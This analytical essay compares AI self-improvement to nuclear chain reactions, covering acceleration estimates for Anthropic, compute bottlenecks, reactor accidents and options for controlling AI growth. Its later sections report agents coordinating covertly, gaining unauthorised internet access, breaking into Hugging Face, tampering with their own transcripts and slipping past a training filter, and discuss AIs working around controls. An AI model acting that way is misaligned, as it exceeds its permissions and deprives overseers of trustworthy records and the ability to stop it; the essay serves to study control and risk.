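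Staff gave much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a person's productivity isn't the company's rate of progress. Amdahl's law could reconcile the two figures. If half of the research process went 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, the whole would go 1.8 times faster.

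Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead based his estimate on the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone gave each researcher an uplift above two in every economic model he considered. Some of his colleagues disagree.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
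|---|---|---|
| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times, October 2026 | Anthropic staff, about themselves |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic |
| Research tasks that Claude leads | 26 percent, August 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
| Rate of improvement since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's scores |
| The same, with other companies' models | 1.4 times | METR |
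| Strength of the feedback loop | About 0.6, where one is the threshold | Derived from Cunningham and colleagues, who used Anthropic staff's estimates |

Every row depends at least partly on data from Anthropic. The last three rows are also not fully independent of one another, since Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.

Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the details would show other developers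 how to go faster.

METR's judgement still deserves some weight, for two reasons. First, METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when its review of the company's February risk report found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Second, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside METR, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

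Even if the factor of 1.9 is right, it doesn't determine k. In the toy model, a rise in k from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the settled total by 1.9, from 1.05 to 2. But in the example where k rose steadily from 0.80, the total had also roughly doubled, from 5 to 9.9, by the time k reached one. In the first case, progress would level off at about twice the old rate unless k rose further. In the second, it would keep accelerating. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two cases.

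The rest of the industry shows less of a change. The best score on Epoch's own index, which covers every developer's released models, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These are fair objections to claims that the whole industry has already taken off. They are weaker evidence about k, because new ideas become harder to find, so a steady rise could mean that AI is contributing nothing or that it is contributing just enough to offset the growing difficulty.

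Models can also reach the top of a test's scale just when measuring their progress matters most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks an AI to reproduce the results of published papers. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale within 15 months. Once models score that high, the test can't be used to tell whether progress has sped up or stopped.

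### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to what the company's models can do. It sets a threshold that Anthropic crosses when AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez writes that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

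In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this line. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Fitting a trend to 1.5, 1.7 and METR's 1.9 on an inverse plot and extending it to zero would be misleading, because the numbers are partly successive estimates of the same acceleration. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR added data on newer, unreleased models.

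*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In an amended prospectus, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

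Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scornful of Anthropic's safety announcements, notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This legal risk makes the filing more credible than an ordinary announcement. It also gives the company a reason to declare a danger early, because investors can sue over one it failed to disclose.

In the filing, Anthropic announced a crossing that it expected from the trend, as Fermi did. But Fermi extrapolated to k = 1, while Anthropic's threshold is research going twice as fast. A company whose research stayed at exactly that speed forever would meet the threshold without ever having an explosion. In the toy model, doubled speed corresponds only to Bostrom's crossover, at k = 0.5.

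### Has it begun?

People at the leading companies have given answers that seem to contradict one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. That month Logan Kilpatrick of Google spoke of seeing "all these early signs" of it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet carry out full recursive self-improvement but might be able to in the near future.

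Most of the contradiction comes from differing definitions. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Under the first definition, self-improvement had certainly begun by the time AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training. In November Amodei was using the third, which no company claims to have reached. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

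A k above one is closest to the second definition, the one on which the statements give the least evidence. The GovAI paper by Geoffrey Hinton and others describes what would follow if AI reached expert level in research, but doesn't claim that it has. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but that threshold is again the doubling of speed.

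Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic's progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding researchers and chips. A loop strength of about 0.6 suggests that it would not have in the first half of 2026, and a subcritical process could produce a doubling of speed. Anthropic had therefore probably not crossed the threshold by November 2026. This conclusion is fairly weak, because the 0.6 comes from a period before most of the models behind METR's striking measurement, and uplift has risen since.

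## What would slow or stop the growth, and could people control it?

A chain reaction with k above one grows until something brings k back down. In a reactor, the reaction itself can do this without anyone touching a control rod, because it changes the conditions that determine k. Those changes can also raise k, so two reactors that start with the same k above one can end very differently. AI research has limits too, mainly that ideas get harder to find and that computing power for experiments is scarce. People could also slow AI research deliberately, but they would understand it much less well than Fermi understood his reactor.

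### Fuel, xenon and heat

Each fission uses up a uranium-235 nucleus, so every chain reaction would eventually run out of fuel. At half a watt, the Chicago pile would have taken about 15 million years to use up one percent of its uranium-235. If its power had kept doubling every 77 seconds, it would have melted before reaching that point, which would otherwise have taken under an hour.

Some of the lighter nuclei that fission leaves behind absorb neutrons, which lowers k. The strongest absorber is xenon-135, most of which forms hours after fission, when iodine-135 decays. Fermi's pile ran at too little power to make a noticeable amount. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, unexpectedly lost power within hours of starting up and then shut down, because xenon was absorbing too many neutrons. Its builders had included about 500 more fuel channels than the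 physicists had asked for, and filling them with uranium raised k enough to overcome the xenon.

Heat changes k sooner. Uranium-238 captures more neutrons when it is hot, because the motion of its nuclei widens the range of neutron energies they can capture. Water expands as it warms, so it slows fewer neutrons. These effects usually lower k, but according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, warming the water raises k at first in an over-moderated reactor, which has more moderator than it needs.

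### A reactor that ends its own surge

TRIGA research reactors rely on heat to shut themselves down. According to Simnad, Foushee and West (1976), they were designed so that if an operator suddenly raised k as far as the reactor allowed, the hot fuel would end the surge before it damaged the core.

The fuel contains zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen acts as a moderator, so the moderator heats up together with the uranium. Hot hydrogen can speed up a slow neutron instead of slowing it further, and faster neutrons are less likely to split uranium-235. The IAEA notes that this effect does not depend on any external controls. Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959) reported in *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor* that the rising fuel temperature, rather than steam bubbles in the water, did most to slow the reaction.

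A simple model shows how such a surge ends. Let x be the amount by which k starts above the prompt critical value, and E the heat released so far. Suppose that this heat lowers k by aE, where a is a constant. If we ignore delayed neutrons and cooling, the power P changes at the rate

dP/dt = (x − aE)P/l

where l is the prompt generation time. Since P is also the rate at which E rises, dividing by P gives dP/dE = (x − aE)/l, and so

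P = (xE − aE²/2)/l

The power peaks when E = x/a. By then k has fallen by x, and the reactor is exactly prompt critical. The power returns to zero when E = 2x/a, which leaves k as far below prompt critical as it was above at the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought a k of 1.02 could have left part of Chicago closed to people. That value is 0.0135 above prompt critical. If each degree of heating lowers k by 0.0001, a typical value for TRIGA fuel, the power peaks after the fuel has warmed by 135°C and the pulse ends after 270°C. By then k is 0.993, which is subcritical even counting delayed neutrons. Operators of TRIGA reactors produce such pulses on purpose by shooting a rod out of the core with compressed air. They limit the size of the jump in k because a larger jump makes the fuel hotter.

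With the feedback of TRIGA fuel, warming by 65°C would cancel an excess of 0.65 percent, so *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is wrong to say that a reactor explodes if it goes "0.65 percent further" than critical. The supplement does mention that builders can under-moderate a reactor so that the reaction slows when the reactor overheats, but its claim about 0.65 percent leaves this out.

### SL-1 and Chernobyl

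Feedback that lowers k can still come too late. SL-1 was a small US Army reactor in Idaho. On 3 January 1961 an operator doing maintenance lifted its central control rod by about half a metre, which raised k to roughly 1.02. The reactor was built for three megawatts, but within milliseconds its power reached about 20 gigawatts. Heat then ended the surge, as in a TRIGA, but much of the effect came from boiling the water and breaking up the fuel. Part of the fuel had already vaporised. The steam drove the water above the core into the lid of the vessel, and all three operators died.

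At Chernobyl, heat raised k. The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat, so the water's main effect on the reaction was to absorb neutrons. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer of them, so the power rose and more water boiled. On 26 April 1986 the operators were running the reactor at low power for a test. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, had built up, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to enter from above. Graphite sections attached to the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly raised k there. The power surged and destroyed the reactor.

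A k of about 1.02 was harmless in a TRIGA reactor but fatal in the SL-1 reactor. To predict how a surge will end, an operator has to know, besides k, whether the growth raises or lowers k, how soon it does so, and how much harm the reactor can do in the meantime.

### Ideas that get harder to find

A better AI is a better researcher, which helps it improve AI further, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The research returns, r, measure whether the gains in research ability outweigh the loss of easy discoveries.

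If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the GovAI paper discussed earlier. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. But the value of r is uncertain enough that there might be no explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the runs where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, and in 85 percent of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

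Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect it because AI will probably improve some parts of training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Some parts also have limited room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of what the hardware allows, it can improve by at most a factor of two. AI probably helps most where people can check results easily, as with this code, so rapid early gains there would be weak evidence about progress in other parts of training.

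Training data may also run short. According to the GovAI paper, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn by attempting problems and having their answers checked automatically. AI research resembles coding in this respect, so self-improvement could continue even while slow laboratory experiments held back progress in biology.

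### Can more researchers replace more chips?

A company that automated its research could have millions of AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments than before. How much the extra researchers would help depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing per researcher.

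Economists often combine the two inputs in the formula

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is the total research effort, K is computing for experiments, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on computing. Set K, L and F to one today, and γ to one half. If σ is below one, the exponent on L is negative, so the term with L shrinks towards zero as researchers are added. Research effort then has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers there are.

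| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

Once effort is near the ceiling, it can hardly grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with σ below one, an explosion would require each advance to make the next proportional gain easier. But then a fixed team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

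The ceiling also depends on γ, which corresponds to computing's share of research spending today. With σ at 0.71, a share of two-thirds would lower the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8, and a share of one-fifth would raise it to 56. So people who agree on σ can still disagree about how much a company could speed up its research.

### The conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing and staff between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this shift, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing.

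They then changed the input to the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, because a company that builds larger models may need larger experiments to learn what works at that size. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

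The data can't show which version is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is very different from the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define research differently.

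The higher estimate also depends on the data and method used. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but only 0.89 is below one, and its margin of error includes one. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

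Four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Tom Davidson argued against a severe bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was answering researchers at Epoch AI who had used a σ of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. He calculated that this value would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. He found any limit below ten times implausible and thought σ most likely lay between 0.83 and one.

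Davidson gave several reasons to expect easier substitution in AI research than in a factory. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and design better ones, while a washing-machine factory has few such options. Studies of factories also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones, and typically cover only a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines. Applying their results to a millionfold change is a very long extrapolation. This objection also applies to his own range, since nobody has observed AI research under such conditions either.

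He replies to the argument about large experiments that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability. He adds that training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing over the previous ten years. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the leading companies may have gained a larger share of the world's chips over those years. The number of researchers also grew, which could have hidden some of the slowdown caused by having fewer large experiments.

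Even without a ceiling on research effort, computing could keep progress from accelerating. At σ = 1, research effort can rise without limit, but a one percent increase in researchers raises it by only a fraction of one percent, equal to researchers' share of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that computing accounts for about two-thirds of spending. That would cut the effective returns to about a third of their value, and their central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.6.

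Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams could go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Only AI companies can do most of this research.

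### A ceiling far above people

A limit on AI progress could still allow systems far beyond human ability. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a post written when GPT-4 was among the largest models, argues that there is little room for a sudden jump. Each round of self-improvement needs a new training run, and the post assumes that reaching the next level takes about ten times as much computing power. It also argues that the brain is already close to the best practical design, because evolution explored many alternatives and kept arriving at similar ones. That would make it unlikely that a new method will suddenly use computing power thousands of times more efficiently.

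Even if the post is right that the brain is near the limit of efficiency, that limit would not keep a whole AI system near the human level. The post estimates that the brain computes on about ten watts. A data centre drawing a gigawatt has 100 million times as much power, so it could do the work of 100,000 brains even if its chips were a thousand times less efficient. The post is arguing against a leap within days, and its argument is much stronger against that than against a large rise over years.

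A ceiling on research speed might also come too late to prevent a dramatic change. If σ were 0.83, research could still go up to 32 times as fast, making a year of progress at today's pace in 11 days, until the growing difficulty of finding ideas slowed it down. Davidson expects this kind of bottleneck to have little effect at first and a large effect only after AI labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. He put the chance of a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

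### What could people use as a control rod?

A cadmium rod is a good control because it lowers k directly, almost immediately, and by an amount that Fermi could measure for each centimetre of rod. This let him predict the effect of each withdrawal. Nobody can make such a prediction for a change in an AI laboratory's staff or computing budget.

Delay also matters more when growth is fast. If capability doubled every month and officials needed six months to notice, agree on a limit and enforce it, capability would have risen 64-fold by the time they acted.

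Limiting computing power looks like the most practical way to control the growth. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that leading AI research depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Local opposition has already slowed the growth of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

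However, a cap on computing would slow AI research without necessarily bringing it below the threshold. In the growth equation from earlier, once AIs do all the research, software improves at the rate δC^λ·A^(λ−β). If λ is one, halving the computing, C, halves this rate, so the software takes twice as long to reach any given level. But r doesn't change, so progress that was accelerating continues to accelerate. The cap is more like lengthening the time between neutron generations in a reactor than like inserting cadmium, which absorbs neutrons and lowers the multiplication factor.

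Limiting only the computing for experiments is less reliable than capping all computing, which also limits AI researchers because they run on chips. Its effect depends on σ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing. With 100 times today's researchers, halving the computing for experiments would cut research effort by half if σ were 0.5, but by only 5 percent if σ were 2. This control would therefore work best when an explosion without new chips was least likely anyway.

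AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. If the next model took three months to train, a generation would last at least a year. With a k of 1.2, a thousandfold rise in the number of improvements per generation would take 38 years with one-year generations, compared with nine and a half years with three-month generations. The actual effect would depend on how well inspectors could detect companies secretly using newer models.

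The GovAI paper suggests that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs in data centres. The limit on capability growth is closest to Fermi's method of watching the intensity and adjusting the rod. But it requires a reliable way to measure capabilities, and AI tests often have too low a maximum score or measure only part of what a model can do. The paper also warns that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

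Some company leaders have asked for outside limits. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its own position. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. Evaluators would improve measurement, as better instruments do in a reactor, but they couldn't slow the growth, as control rods do, unless somebody gave them the power to stop a training run.

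### When the process can push back

Yudkowsky points out that an AI, unlike uranium, might work around its control rod. This is a concern only if the control obstructs something the AI is trying to do, which needn't be growth or self-improvement. The AI must also understand the control well enough to plan around it, have the access to carry out the plan, and succeed before people notice and stop it.

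A compiler that optimises itself meets none of these conditions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face met most of them, but for a different kind of control. OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but according to the GovAI paper, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The tampering matters especially here because people rely on transcripts to see what the agents are doing, whereas neutrons in a reactor can't alter the counter that measures them.

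The incident shows that agents can get around a restriction while pursuing an ordinary task, but not that these agents wanted to prevent a shutdown or speed up AI research.

People can also resist controls on AI. A company might keep training because it expects a rival to do so, and a government might do the same for fear of losing a military advantage. Fermi could put the control rod back into his reactor without worrying that someone else's would overtake it. Controls on AI therefore have to work on competing developers as well as on the AI itself, even if no AI ever resists them.

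### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August on models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

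On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

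These cases show that a leading company can interrupt its own training, even at considerable commercial cost. They are much weaker evidence that anyone else could make it do so, because the companies chose when to stop, which work to pause and what would count as safe enough to continue. To test external control, an outside body would have to halt a run that the company wanted to finish and check that it had stopped.

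The pauses were also prompted by agents escaping their restrictions, rather than by a measurement of how fast AI was improving. In the Hugging Face case, the attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The pauses also don't show much about how an AI might resist being stopped. A company can cut off a model that runs only on its own machines, but the GovAI paper warns that more capable systems might keep operating elsewhere.

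It is also unclear how much the pauses slowed research. METR's twofold figure for Anthropic covers progress since October 2025, so a partial pause of several weeks would be hard to detect in it.

Putting a control rod into a pile makes the neutron population fall, whereas pausing AI research leaves existing models as capable as before. If the supply of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a company whose stock grew at the same rate would have 1.8 times as many chips after a six-month pause. If AIs did all the research and λ were one, progress would then restart 1.8 times as fast as when it stopped.
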